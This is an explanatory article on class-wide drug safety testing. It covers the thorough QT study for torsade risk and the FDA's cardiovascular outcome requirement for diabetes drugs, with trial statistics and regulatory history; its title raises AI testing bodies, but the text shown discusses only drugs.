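# Class-wide drug testing requirements prompted by harms in several companies' products, and whether AI testing bodies could impose the like

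## Drug approval and the idea of a class-wide test

A class-wide testing requirement is a test that a regulator expects of every product in a defined group, whether or not that product has shown a problem. The two main cases come from drug regulation. Several unrelated drugs had turned out to cause a dangerous heart rhythm, so under an international guideline completed in 2005, companies check nearly every new drug for a small disturbance of the heart's electrical cycle, typically in a dedicated trial called the thorough QT study. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adopted the second policy in 2008 and withdrew it in March 2020. It expected the sponsor of every new drug for type 2 diabetes (the company that develops the drug and applies for its approval) to show that the drug did not raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes by more than a set amount.

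Chong (2018) put the idea most plainly in *Introductory Remarks* to the FDA's outside advisers on diabetes drugs. The advisers were to vote on whether sponsors should have to rule out an unacceptable heart risk "regardless of the presence or absence of a signal" during development. A safety signal is evidence strong enough to justify investigating whether a product causes a harm, but not to settle the question. Demanding a trial from a company whose drug has produced no signal is harder to justify than demanding one after a signal, and the justification depends on how little anyone knows about a drug when it goes on sale.

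### How a drug reaches the market

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell a drug. In the European Union, the European Medicines Agency evaluates most new medicines and recommends a decision, which the European Commission then takes. Companies sell the same product in many countries and would rather not repeat trials for each of them, so regulators and industry bodies negotiate common technical guidelines through the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), known until 2015 as the International Conference on Harmonisation. The ICH recommends each finished guideline to its member regulators, which put it into effect in their own jurisdictions. The ICH itself has no power over companies. The thorough QT study came about through an ICH guideline, *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), usually known by its code,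 E14.

A sponsor first tests a drug in the laboratory and on animals. Before giving it to people in the United States, the sponsor sends the FDA its animal toxicity results, manufacturing details and trial plans, and the agency has 30 days to object. Objections are rare, according to the FDA's *Step 3*, part of its patient guide to the process. Three phases of human trials follow. Phase 1 enrols 20 to 100 people, most of them healthy volunteers, for several months to learn how much of the drug people can tolerate. Phase 2 enrols up to several hundred patients and lasts up to two years. These studies are too small to establish a benefit, so researchers use them mainly to look for side effects and plan the larger trials. Phase 3 enrols 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and provides most of the safety data. About 70 per cent of drugs get past phase 1, a third of those get past phase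 2, and 25 to 30 per cent of the remainder get past phase 3, so six or seven of every hundred drugs that enter human testing get through all three phases.

The sponsor of a surviving drug then files a New Drug Application with all of its data and a proposed label. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to accept the application for review. The review takes 6 to 10 months, according to the FDA's *Step 4*. Physicians, statisticians and pharmacologists each examine their own part, and inspectors visit trial sites to look for fabricated or withheld data. The FDA then approves the drug or sends a "complete response letter" refusing approval and giving its reasons. It can also ask for further studies, and the sponsor must then decide whether the drug is worth the expense. A company that wants approval therefore has good reason to run any study the FDA has indicated it wants.

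The FDA has been asking for less evidence of benefit. Its traditional norm was two convincing trials. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026), both writing as FDA officials, announced that one trial would now be enough if the sponsor adds confirmatory evidence, such as data on the drug's mechanism or on related drugs. They calculate that an inert substance would get a falsely favourable result from one trial 250 times in 10,000, and from both of two trials only 6 times, but argue that better biological knowledge makes up the difference. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 the most common number of studies behind a new approval was already one. In June 2026 the FDA wrote the new default into draft guidance, though the law has not changed, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's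 advisory *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026). Besides testing benefit, a second trial added patients in whom harms could appear. Prasad and Makary pair the change with a plan to gather more data after approval.

Much of the work of finding a drug's harms already happens after approval. Complete safety information at the time of approval is impossible, according to the FDA's *Step 5*. Doctors, patients and companies report suspected harms through a programme called MedWatch, FDA staff search large databases of health records and insurance claims, and the agency can add cautions to a drug's label. Trials miss rare harms mostly because too few people take part. If a drug causes a fatal heart rhythm in one patient in 10,000 and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is only about one chance in four of even one case, and the investigators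 may well attribute a single case to bad luck. Among a million users there would be about a hundred cases.

A drug that raises the risk of something common is hard to catch for a different reason. Some people with type 2 diabetes have heart attacks whatever drugs they take, and a doctor can't tell which heart attacks a particular drug caused. Only a comparison of rates between large groups can show the excess.

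### Surrogate endpoints and HbA1c

The outcomes that matter to patients, living longer and feeling or functioning better, can take years to measure, so trials often use a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for the outcome. The FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* gives the example of blood pressure. Many trials of many different drugs have shown that lowering it prevents strokes, so a sponsor can now measure blood pressure in a fairly small trial instead of waiting for strokes in a large one. The FDA calls a surrogate "validated" once this kind of evidence has accumulated. Between 2010 and 2012, it approved 45 per cent of new drugs based on a surrogate. Arnold & Porter note that in its June 2026 draft the FDA prefers direct clinical outcomes where they are feasible, and Prasad and Makary give reliance on a surrogate as one reason to ask for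 a second trial after all.

For diabetes drugs the surrogate is HbA1c, which is haemoglobin with glucose irreversibly attached. Haemoglobin is the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells, and because these cells live for months, HbA1c reflects average blood sugar over the previous two or three months. Two large trials, one in type 1 diabetes (1993) and one in type 2 (1998), found that patients whose doctors lowered their blood sugar more intensively suffered less damage to the small vessels of the eye, kidney and nerves. On this basis the FDA's draft guidance *Diabetes Mellitus* (2023) treats a fall in HbA1c as enough for ordinary approval, with no later trial to confirm that patients' eyes or kidneys benefited.

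The same measurement does not work for the large vessels, where heart attacks and strokes begin. Lisa Yanoff, an FDA official who spoke after Chong at the 2018 meeting, gave two reasons. Heart risk in diabetes also depends on age, weight, kidney function, blood fats and inflammation. It also starts to rise at blood sugar levels below the threshold for diabetes, and rises more gradually than the risk to small vessels. She pointed out that a surrogate can be valid for one outcome and not for another.

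Most people with diabetes die of heart disease or stroke, so the FDA was approving drugs on a blood sugar measurement that could not predict patients' most common cause of death. A drug might lower blood sugar and still harm the heart by some other route, and by 2008 there was evidence, most prominently about rosiglitazone, that this might have happened.

### The QT interval and torsade de pointes

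Each heartbeat begins with an electrical discharge that sweeps through the ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, and makes them contract. The muscle cells then recharge before the next beat. An electrocardiogram records this activity from the surface of the body, showing the discharge as a sharp spike and the recharging as a lower hump. The QT interval runs from the start of the spike to the end of the hump, usually about 400 milliseconds. It shortens when the heart speeds up, so researchers correct it for heart rate and call the result QTc.

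Heart cells recharge mostly by letting potassium flow out, and one of the main exits is a pore in the cell membrane called the hERG channel. Many drugs with no connection to the heart fit inside this pore and block it. Potassium then leaves more slowly, so the cells take longer to recover and the QT interval lengthens. During this longer recovery, some cells may fire too early and set off torsade de pointes, a fast rhythm whose tracing seems to twist around its baseline. It often stops by itself, but it can turn into ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers without pumping, and the patient may die suddenly.

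The QT interval is a surrogate for a harm, as HbA1c is for a benefit, but it is less exact. The ICH calls it an imperfect biomarker in E14. The link with torsade is clearest for drugs that lengthen the interval substantially, while those that add about 5 milliseconds or less do not appear to cause it. In diabetes, regulators found that HbA1c could not show whether a drug was safe for the heart, and asked sponsors to count heart attacks, strokes and deaths instead. For torsade they rely on the surrogate, because the rhythm is so rare that a trial large enough to compare rates would be far larger than the rest of a drug's development.

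### Ruling out a risk

Both tests rely on safety trials designed to show that any harm from a drug is smaller than some limit, whereas most trials are designed to show that a drug has an effect.

Suppose half the patients in a trial receive a new diabetes drug and half a placebo, both on top of their usual care. The hazard ratio is the rate of events on the drug divided by the rate in the comparison group. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio of 1.3 means events occur at a 30 per cent higher rate on the drug. Because chance may have pushed the trial's estimate up or down, statisticians calculate a 95 per cent confidence interval around it, using a method that would capture the true ratio in 95 of every 100 such trials. The regulator sets a risk margin, which is the increase in harm that the trial must rule out. The drug passes if the upper end of the interval is below the margin.

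Yanoff's slides included worked examples with a margin of 1.3, each built on 611 events in total. In one, 326 events occur in the drug group and 285 in the comparison group, giving a hazard ratio of 1.14 with a confidence interval of 0.98 to 1.33. The drug fails because the upper end of the interval exceeds the margin. In another, ten of those events occur in the comparison group instead, making the split 316 to 295. The ratio is then 1.07, the interval runs from 0.92 to 1.25, and the drug passes. The test gives the regulator an upper limit on the plausible increase in risk. The failing result would not prove that the drug does harm, since its interval includes 1, and a drug with the passing result could still raise the risk by about 20 per cent.

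That upper limit depends almost entirely on how many events the trial collects, and very little on how many patients it enrols. With *a* events in one group and *b* in the other, it is roughly the hazard ratio multiplied by exp(1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*)). By Yanoff's figures, a trial of a drug that truly has no effect needs 88 events for a 90 per cent chance of excluding a ratio of 2.0, 611 to exclude 1.3 and 4,627 to exclude 1.1. If 3 per cent of patients have an event each year, 4,627 events take about 154,000 patient-years of observation. Any margin is therefore a compromise between the risk a regulator would like to exclude and the size of trial that is practical to run.

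The formula also gives the best reason for testing drugs that have shown no signal. In the main trials behind the approval of sitagliptin, a diabetes drug that predates the 2008 policy, investigators recorded serious heart disorders in 9 of 1,564 patients on the drug and 3 of 778 on comparators. The ratio is about 1.5, with an interval from roughly 0.4 to 5.5, so the drug could have halved the risk or multiplied it by five. The trials also excluded people with recent acute heart trouble, among whom most events would have occurred. A clean record from such a programme is weak evidence of safety, because a harmful drug could easily have had the same record.

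### Measures that resemble a class-wide test

Pharmacologists use "class" for drugs that act in the same way, but a class-wide requirement may cover a much wider range of drugs. The diabetes policy covered every new drug for lowering blood sugar in type 2 diabetes, whatever its mechanism, and E14 covers most new drugs that enter the bloodstream.

Regulators sometimes require the same warning on a whole class of drugs. In 1970 a large American trial, the University Group Diabetes Program, reported that patients on the drug tolbutamide plus diet died of cardiovascular causes at about two and a half times the rate of patients on diet alone. US regulations later required a special warning on all sulfonylureas, the family that includes tolbutamide. No sponsor had to collect any data, and a safe sulfonylurea would have carried the same warning as a dangerous one.

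The FDA can also order a study of one drug after approval, a power that Congress strengthened in 2007. If the order rests on a signal from the drug itself, it has no bearing on other companies' products. The distinction is less clear for diabetes drugs, because the FDA carried out its class-wide policy through these orders, one drug at a time. In the standard wording, which Chong displayed with a blank for the product's name, the FDA cited signals of heart risk "with some medications" for the disease and said the available data had not definitively excluded the same risk for this one. Each order covered a single drug, but it was part of a class-wide requirement because the reason given applied equally to the next company's drug.

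Withdrawing a drug protects the people who would have taken it, but doesn't show which other products may share the fault. The antihistamines terfenadine and astemizole left the market over torsade, and those withdrawals by themselves revealed nothing about the next antihistamine or antibiotic. *The Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2002), the preliminary concept paper behind E14, shows the step from removing drugs to testing them all. It lists the drugs that regulators had withdrawn, restricted or refused, then recommends a systematic heart tracing for all new drugs early in human trials, "whether or not positive findings were noted" in the laboratory.

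## Recognising a signal across several companies' drugs

The company that makes a drug usually knows more about it than anyone else, yet its own trials will often miss a rare harm. If a drug causes an event in one patient in 10,000, the chance that none of *n* patients has the event is 0.9999^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is just under 30,000. The company therefore needs about 30,000 patients for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one case. Dividing three by the risk gives roughly the same number.

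Torsade is at least that rare. Wheeler (2010), who worked for a company that runs QT trials, put it at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 of the patients taking a drug that causes it, so the number of patients needed is 30,000 to 300,000. Real applications include far fewer people. At the 2018 meeting that Chong introduced, FDA official Patrick Archdeacon said how many people had taken each of three diabetes drugs when its sponsor applied for approval. The totals were 1,857 for exenatide, 3,276 for sitagliptin and 4,042 for saxagliptin.

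Even a trial of 30,000 patients may miss the danger, because it may not include the people at risk. Wheeler notes that torsade often appears only after a patient starts a second drug or develops another illness. If the danger is confined to people taking an interacting medicine, and the trial excludes them, enrolling more patients will not reveal it.

### Too few heart attacks to judge

Heart attacks and strokes are common enough that every large diabetes programme before 2008 recorded a few. In a background document for the same meeting, the FDA (2018) compared the events in three applications under review when it issued its 2008 policy with those in the large trials that followed. The table adds the lowest upper limit on the hazard ratio that each count could be expected to give if the drug had no effect and the events split evenly between two equal groups.

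| Drug | Events in the application | Best upper limit | Events in the later trial | Best upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saxagliptin | 40 | 1.86 | 1,222 | 1.12 |
| Liraglutide | 38 | 1.89 | 1,302 | 1.11 |
| Alogliptin | 18 | 2.52 | 621 | 1.17 |

So even if a drug was harmless, trials with 18 events could not have ruled out a doubling of risk. The actual evidence was weaker still, because the groups were unequal and the patients were unlike the people who would later take the drugs. The patients were mostly in their fifties, and the liraglutide trials excluded anyone with significant cardiovascular disease. Few stayed on treatment for long. In the main saxagliptin trials, 1,080 patients took the drug for a year or more, and none of the exenatide trials kept a placebo group past 28 weeks.

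With so few events, the result also depended on which ones the reviewers counted. Saxagliptin's 40 events were 23 among 3,356 patients on the drug and 17 among 1,251 on comparators. The odds ratio, which is close to the hazard ratio when events are uncommon, was 0.52, which would mean the drug roughly halved the risk. When the reviewers used a broader list of diagnoses, they found 141 events and a ratio of 0.96. The later trial, which had 1,222 events, showed no protection.

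No one had collected the events with this question in mind, either. Investigators at each site described what they saw in their own words, and coders then filed the description under a standard term. Archdeacon showed that the same heart attack could be filed as a cardiac disorder, as an abnormal test result if the investigator had written down only the change on the heart tracing, or as a complication of a procedure. Someone counting only cardiac disorders would miss heart attacks filed in the other two categories.

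A regulator is better placed than any single sponsor to recognise a harm shared by several companies' drugs, because it holds every company's application and receives doctors' reports about every product. Several weak pieces of evidence can add up to a signal, though for torsade this took more than ten years.

### Torsade in one drug after another

*Dealing with Global Safety Issues* (Stockbridge, Morganroth and colleagues, 2013) is the main history of the episode. Two of its four writers were FDA scientists when they did the work, a third had led for the European Union on E14, and the fourth worked for a company that sells heart-safety services. They are mostly judging their own side, and fairly harshly.

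Until the late 1970s, most of the non-cardiac drugs that doctors had linked to torsade were psychiatric drugs for disabling illnesses. Two angina drugs, prenylamine and lidoflazine, left European markets in 1988 and 1989. Concern rose sharply when reports of torsade began to involve drugs for hay fever, incontinence and heartburn, because few people would accept a risk of sudden death to relieve hay fever.

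| Drug | Use | Introduced | Withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terodiline | Urinary incontinence | 1986 | 1991 |
| Terfenadine | Hay fever | 1982 | 1998 |
| Sertindole | Schizophrenia | 1996 | 1998, later reintroduced |
| Astemizole | Hay fever | 1986 | 1999 |
| Grepafloxacin | Bacterial infection | 1997 | 1999 |
| Cisapride | Heartburn | 1988 | 2000 |

Doctors noticed terodiline's effect on the heart in 1988, two years after it reached the market, and reported cases through the Yellow Card scheme, Britain's national system for reporting suspected drug reactions. Years later, Ford, Wood and Daly used those cards to trace eight survivors and look for inherited differences in how they broke down the drug (*CYP2D6 and CYP2C19 genotypes of patients with terodiline cardiotoxicity*). Many doctors had reported their cases only after hearing of the link. Stockbridge and colleagues estimate that doctors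 report perhaps 10 to 20 per cent of reactions, so a regulator relying on reports sees only a fraction of the harm until publicity brings a sudden surge of them. Terodiline was never sold in the United States, so the FDA had no American cases to learn from.

According to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, physicians at the National Naval Medical Center in Bethesda, Maryland, recognised the first case of torsades de pointes linked to terfenadine in the autumn of 1989. The patient, a 39-year-old woman, had been fainting on and off for two days. The FDA's *Ventricular Arrhythmia (Torsades de Pointes) Occurring in Association with Terfenadine Use* reports that she was taking terfenadine with an antibiotic and had added ketoconazole, an antifungal drug, on her own initiative. Her QTc was 655 milliseconds, when about 400 is usual.

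In June 1990 the FDA took the drug to its outside advisers. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet reported at the time that the agency had 14 reports of torsade, 11 of them American, and put the American rate at 0.3 cases per million prescriptions. That rate implies about 37 million prescriptions. Even if doctors had reported only one case in ten, no trial of realistic size would have found the problem. The manufacturer, Marion Merrell Dow, sorted the 25 cases of QT prolongation or arrhythmia it knew of worldwide. Eight patients had taken an overdose, six were also taking ketoconazole or one of a family of antibiotics, six had liver disease and five had heart disease. The company argued that the patients with cirrhosis or on ketoconazole had in effect overdosed too, because their bodies could not clear the drug.

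Paula Botstein, an FDA official, then told the committee that astemizole, made by Marion Merrell Dow's competitor Janssen, could also cause torsade, and that another antihistamine, not yet approved, appeared to lengthen the QT interval. Marion Merrell Dow could hardly have established this from its own files. The advisers settled for a fuller label, partly because other antihistamines appeared to share the problem. All their options concerned terfenadine alone, and singling out one product is hard to justify when its rivals may be no better.

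An experiment in 1993 confirmed the company's guess about overdoses. Investigators gave six healthy volunteers ordinary doses of terfenadine for a week and then added ketoconazole (NEJM Clinician, 1993). All six then had unmetabolised terfenadine in their blood and a longer QT interval, and four had to stop the ketoconazole within a week because of changes on their heart tracings. Normally an enzyme called CYP3A4 converts almost all of the drug into fexofenadine before it reaches the general circulation. Terfenadine blocks the heart's potassium current, but fexofenadine relieves hay fever without doing so. Ketoconazole, the antibiotic erythromycin and grapefruit juice inhibit the enzyme, as the review *Beyond Body Weight* explains, so terfenadine builds up. Patients taking terfenadine alone were mostly safe. Heart tracings from the drug's development had shown no problem, which Pater (2005),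 in *Methodological considerations in the design of trials for safety assessment*, attributes partly to cardiologists reportedly measuring them by eye or with callipers.

Warnings followed, but terfenadine stayed on sale until a replacement was available. The FDA proposed removing it in January 1997 because the agency had approved fexofenadine, which gave the same benefit without the danger (FDA, 1998). France asked for a European review the next month. The review committee recommended withdrawing the 120-milligram tablets and keeping the smaller doses with amended instructions (EMA, *Terfenadine*). American patients were exposed for more than eight years after the Bethesda case.

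Cisapride, which CYP3A4 also breaks down, came on the American market in 1993 and repeated the pattern on a larger scale. The FDA had 12 reports of QT prolongation or related arrhythmias by January 1995, 34 by April 1996, 131 by June 1997, 273 by May 1998 and 341 by January 2000. Of those 341 patients, 80 died, and 126 had been taking a drug that inhibits the enzyme. Wheeler recounts that doctors kept prescribing such combinations even though the label had warned against them for years. The maximum American dose was 80 milligrams a day, twice the European one, and reports came in at about ten times the European rate. A regulator looking only at European data could reasonably have thought the drug's risks acceptable.

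Sertindole's signal was different because the only evidence of danger was a surrogate measure, a longer QT interval in trials. In 1995 and 1996 the British regulator approved sertindole and an antihistamine, mizolastine, although sertindole had lengthened the interval markedly, by over 20 milliseconds, and mizolastine modestly. No trial patient on either drug had developed torsade, and nobody had settled how much prolongation was too much, so European governments disagreed about how to interpret the results.

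### One mechanism behind the cases

These drugs treated different illnesses and had unrelated chemical structures, but basic research found a link between them. Biologists first described the hERG channel in 1994, and laboratories could then make cells that carried it and test any compound on them. The great majority of drugs known to lengthen the QT interval turned out to block the channel. After that, a torsade report about an antihistamine was also evidence about antibiotics and heartburn remedies that blocked the same channel, and a company could check a new molecule before giving it to anyone.

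Regulators had started to discuss the problem before they had this explanation. At a meeting in Philadelphia in the early 1990s, academics, FDA physicians and company scientists debated whether QT prolongation was a benefit or a harm, since some drugs for irregular heart rhythms work by lengthening the interval. They concluded that prolongation should count against a drug, and Botstein and her FDA colleague Raymond Lipicky urged companies to study how the effect rose with dose and how patients metabolised the drug. In November 1994 the organisers of a trial of d-sotalol stopped it early because more patients were dying on the drug than on placebo. The drug acts purely by prolonging the QT interval, so the result made it difficult to argue that prolongation was generally good for the heart.

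The first formal document on testing came only in December 1997, when the European Union's committee on medicines, prompted partly by the dispute over sertindole and mizolastine, published a "points to consider" paper on the QT effects of non-cardiac drugs. It recommended laboratory studies before the first human dose and careful heart tracings in trials, which cardiologists would read by hand. Companies were hostile at first because of the extra work. An academic editorial the following year complained that doctors were adding a drug to the list of implicated drugs almost every week, and suggested that regulators might one day demand proof that a new molecule does not block potassium channels.

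Experts discussed the methods in detail at conferences in Europe in 1999 and the United States in 2000. In March 2001 Health Canada issued a draft that was much blunter than the European paper. Under the draft, the regulator could refuse a drug for QT prolongation even if nobody had suffered an arrhythmia, or because the company had not investigated the effect properly. The FDA had been circulating an internal draft since 1999, and in November 2002 it and Health Canada produced the concept paper that proposed testing all new drugs. The ICH received that paper in February 2003 and adopted E14 in May 2005.

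By then the case for treating torsade as a general problem was strong. Companies had withdrawn 38 drugs worldwide between 1990 and March 2006, ten of them because of QT prolongation or torsade. Only liver damage had led to more withdrawals. A search of FDA records from 1969 to 1998 found 2,194 reports of QT prolongation and torsade, 93 per cent of them from the final decade. Part of that rise must reflect doctors learning what to look for. The withdrawals are better evidence, because each followed a review of a particular drug.

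Stockbridge and colleagues still criticise the process. They describe a series of useful steps by individuals who hardly consulted one another, with no one responsible for watching for a pattern or organising a response when one appeared. They write that the job of spotting the next such crisis "is no one's". Their criticism seems fair, especially for the early years. An FDA official had named two other suspect antihistamines in June 1990, but the joint proposal to test everything came more than twelve years later.

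### Heart risk in diabetes treatment

Case reports could reveal torsade because it is rare without a drug and has a distinctive ECG tracing. Regulators and companies often act on such evidence. Of 95 products withdrawn over deaths between 1950 and 2013, only eight were withdrawn on the basis of randomised comparisons, according to *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*. The signals for heart attacks in people with diabetes, however, all came from comparisons between groups.

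The oldest trial was the American University Group Diabetes Program, in which an excess of cardiovascular deaths on tolbutamide led to the warning on sulfonylureas. Patients took a fixed 1.5 grams of tolbutamide a day for five to eight years, and the investigators stopped the drug because of those deaths. But deaths from all causes had not risen significantly, which left room to doubt the result.

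The United Kingdom Prospective Diabetes Study established that lowering blood sugar benefits the small vessels in type 2 diabetes. In 1998 it also reported a substudy of 537 patients already taking a sulfonylurea, some of whom added metformin. Those who added it had a lower median HbA1c over the next four years (7.7 per cent against 8.2), but more of them died of diabetes-related causes than those who stayed on a sulfonylurea alone.

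Muraglitazar was the first case in which the harm showed up before approval. It activates two of the receptors through which cells regulate fats and glucose. In 2005, Steven Nissen, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic, and colleagues pooled five of its phase 2 and phase 3 trials. Death, heart attack or stroke occurred in 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug and in 9 of 1,351 on placebo or pioglitazone, an older diabetes drug. The relative risk was 2.23, with a confidence interval from 1.07 to 4.66. Thirteen patients on muraglitazar developed heart failure, against one in the control group. The FDA never approved it. The 44 events were enough to detect the harm only because the apparent effect was so large. With so few events, a drug that raised the risk by a third would most likely have looked harmless.

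Rosiglitazone is an example of that smaller kind of effect. The FDA approved it in 1999, and by 2007 its sponsor, GlaxoSmithKline, had run dozens of trials without settling the question. In May 2007 Nissen and the statistician Kathy Wolski combined 42 trials and reported 43 per cent more heart attacks and 64 per cent more cardiovascular deaths on rosiglitazone than on placebo or other diabetes drugs. The paper alarmed the public.

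The ACCORD trial, published in 2008, tested a blood sugar target rather than a drug. Doctors aimed for an HbA1c of 6 per cent or below in one group and 7 to 7.9 per cent in the other, using whatever medicines they needed. The intensive group had slightly fewer cardiovascular events, 352 against 371, a difference that could easily be chance. But 257 of its patients died, against 203 in the standard group (hazard ratio 1.22, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46). Patients with better readings on the measure the FDA used to approve diabetes drugs had died at a higher rate. The trial could not show why, because the groups differed in how fast blood sugar fell, how many drugs patients took and at what doses. That July the FDA asked its advisers whether drugs with no signal of their own should also undergo long-term cardiovascular trials.

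### How good was the rosiglitazone signal?

The rosiglitazone analysis did the most to start this chain of events, but it is now the least convincing of the analyses. Turner (2020), in *FDA's New Guidance for Industry*, reports an odds ratio for heart attack of 1.43, with an interval from 1.03 to 1.98. The data were therefore compatible with an increase in the odds of anywhere from 3 to 98 per cent. Because the lower end is so close to no difference, a modest change in method could make the result statistically insignificant, and there were several reasonable methods. For instance, a trial in which nobody has a heart attack adds nothing to a pooled odds ratio, although it is some evidence that the drug is safe. Most of the trials had measured blood sugar, and had recorded heart attacks in the haphazard way that Archdeacon described. Turner thought the work so poor that he told the FDA's panel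 to give it no weight.

The panel met on 30 July 2007 and did not agree with him. Twenty of its 23 members accepted that rosiglitazone increased the risk of reduced blood supply to the heart. Patient Care's *FDA Advisers Urge Risk Assessment When Prescribing Rosiglitazone (Avandia)* reports that they found the strongest evidence in three pooled analyses, one by Nissen, one by FDA staff and one by GlaxoSmithKline itself. To the extent that the three used the same trials, their agreement shows that the arithmetic was sound but does not rule out faults in the data. The members then voted 22 to 1 to keep the drug on the market. The two votes are compatible because a drug may carry some extra risk and still suit some patients. The chairman, Clifford Rosen, said that people on insulin or with existing heart disease should probably take something else.

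Only a trial designed to count heart attacks could settle the question, and the one such trial, GlaxoSmithKline's RECORD, had weaknesses. Patients and doctors knew who was taking rosiglitazone, which could influence what they reported. The review *Rosiglitazone, myocardial ischemic risk, and recent regulatory actions* (2012) also criticises how the trial's committee classified possible events. RECORD found no overall increase in cardiovascular deaths and hospital admissions, but many experts did not trust this result. In July 2010 a second panel voted 20 to 12 against withdrawing the drug, and ten of the 20 wanted restrictions as well as stronger warnings. That September the FDA imposed a programme that sharply limited who could receive it.

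The FDA also asked for an independent re-examination of RECORD's events, which Kenneth Mahaffey and colleagues published in 2013. For cardiovascular death, heart attack and stroke combined, they found a hazard ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.78 to 1.17, close to the original figure. In November 2013 the FDA announced that its concern about heart attacks had substantially diminished, and removed the restrictions on prescribing. It ended the programme altogether in December 2015.

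Turner infers that the FDA no longer believed the 2007 analysis, a fair reading of what the agency did. It is less clear that RECORD refuted the analysis. For heart attacks alone, the re-examined hazard ratio was 1.13, with an interval from 0.80 to 1.59 that includes Nissen's 1.43. On the combined outcome, the upper limit of 1.17 would have comfortably met the 1.3 margin that the FDA now applied to new diabetes drugs. Rosiglitazone probably causes few extra heart attacks or none, and the original estimate was probably too high.

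The next drug could be harmful even if the alarm about this one was false, so this weakens the case for the 2008 policy less than it might seem to. It took more than six years, two panels and a re-examined trial to reach even a provisional answer about a drug that had been on sale since 1999. If its sponsor had run a sound outcome trial early on, nobody would have needed to argue over 42 unsuitable ones.

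### What the drugs had in common

The torsade cases shared a physical cause. Terfenadine, cisapride and the others blocked the same channel, so regulators could say exactly what would make a new drug dangerous and could look for it in a few dozen people without waiting for a death. The diabetes drugs that raised safety signals had no common mechanism. Tolbutamide makes the pancreas release more insulin, while muraglitazar and rosiglitazone act on receptors in other tissues. The risk seemed to differ even between drugs in the same family. At the 2007 panel David Graham, an FDA safety official, presented observational data in which patients on pioglitazone had 22 per cent fewer heart attacks than patients on rosiglitazone. The FDA had not finished reviewing those figures, and several panel members objected to receiving them at the last minute. If the figures were right, regulators could not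 have told whether a diabetes drug was safe from knowing how it worked.

The diabetes drugs' sponsors all relied on lower blood sugar as evidence of benefit, but this measure could not show whether a drug was safe for the heart. The evidence was therefore inadequate for the whole group, including drugs that nobody had linked to harm. There was no equivalent of the hERG channel to test.

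## Deciding which drugs must be tested

After recognising a shared harm, a regulator must decide which other drugs might cause it. It can group drugs by how they act, by the disease they treat, or by whether they reach the bloodstream. One way to compare these groupings is to ask which drugs each would have included if regulators had applied it at the first strong signal of each harm.

| Boundary | Drawn after the terfenadine reports (1990) | Drawn after the muraglitazar analysis (2005) |
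|---|---|---|
| Drugs that act the same way | Impossible, because nobody had yet described the hERG channel | Covers rosiglitazone and pioglitazone, misses tolbutamide |
| Drugs for the same disease | Covers astemizole, misses grepafloxacin and cisapride | Covers all diabetes drugs |
| Drugs that reach the bloodstream | Covers all the drugs later withdrawn over torsade | Covers all diabetes drugs, along with antibiotics and hay fever tablets |

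Grouping drugs by mechanism is precise, but it works only once scientists know the mechanism. Grouping them by the disease they treat doesn't require that knowledge, but a harm like torsade can occur with drugs from any branch of medicine. Testing the broadest group of drugs would miss almost no harmful ones, but it would also include many harmless ones.

How serious that drawback is depends on the cost of the test. A study of a few dozen healthy volunteers can show whether a drug lengthens the QT interval. Excluding a hazard ratio of 1.3 takes about 20,000 patient-years of observation if 3 per cent of patients have an event each year, according to the slides from the 2018 meeting that Chong introduced. No regulator would ask for that from the maker of an antibiotic taken for a week. So a regulator can require a cheap test for a broad group of drugs, but needs some further reason to suspect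 the drugs before requiring an expensive one.

### Nearly every drug in the bloodstream

The ICH wrote E14 for new drugs that enter the general circulation. A product that acts where it is applied and hardly spreads, such as a skin cream, may not need a QT study, because too little of it reaches the heart. Drugs for irregular heart rhythms are also outside the guideline, since some of them work by lengthening the QT interval. An approved drug can fall under the guideline again if the sponsor develops a new dose or route, such as an injection in place of a tablet, that puts much more of the drug into the blood.

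Most of the drugs that had caused torsade blocked the hERG channel, so the ICH could have limited testing to drugs that block it in the laboratory. Instead, it said that an adequate investigation of a new drug should measure its effect on the QT interval, whatever the cause. Its reason was that prolongation of this interval on a heart tracing is associated with greater susceptibility to these arrhythmias.

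There are good grounds for that choice. Some drugs lengthen the interval without blocking hERG. A laboratory test also cannot show how much of a compound will reach a patient's heart, and that amount is what made terfenadine dangerous. The body may even turn a harmless compound into one that blocks the channel. Laboratory and human results also sometimes differ. ICH E14 provides for the "very unusual" drug that blocks hERG at low concentrations but has no effect on the QTc of volunteers.

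Regulators also could not take every company's laboratory results on trust. In *FDA's insights*, Ji, Johannesen and Garnett (2025) looked at FDA reviews from 2020 to 2024 in which the agency used laboratory and animal evidence to support a cheaper alternative to the thorough QT study. In a third of these reviews, the reviewers found limitations in the hERG experiment, such as the lack of a reference drug for comparison. The ICH's recommendations for doing the experiment properly took effect only in 2022. If a clean hERG result had been enough to excuse a drug from human testing in 2005, regulators would have had to rely on experiments with no agreed standard.

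Knowledge of the mechanism did shape the exemptions. Ji and colleagues, all at the FDA, explain that the guideline applies mostly to small molecules. Large targeted proteins, including monoclonal antibodies (proteins designed to bind to one particular target), are unlikely to interact directly with the heart's ion channels, so their sponsors need a thorough QT study only if the drug's mechanism or findings in animals or people suggest a risk. If a drug is already known to lengthen the QT interval, closely monitoring heart tracings in later trials may be better than running a special study to confirm the effect.

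Many cancer drugs are too toxic to give to healthy volunteers, so their sponsors usually measure the QT interval in patients, often without a placebo group. This is a weaker test. Of the 424 reports of QT studies that the FDA reviewed between 2016 and August 2024, 27 per cent used this approach, and 79 per cent of those concerned cancer.

In 70 of the 424 reports, about one in six, the drug lengthened the QTc interval. By then companies had become better at discarding hERG blockers early, so the test was still finding effects in drugs that had passed the companies' own screening. In the rest, the sponsor paid for a study that found no such effect. The one-in-six figure overstates how often the test prevents torsade, because many drugs that lengthen the interval slightly will never cause an arrhythmia.

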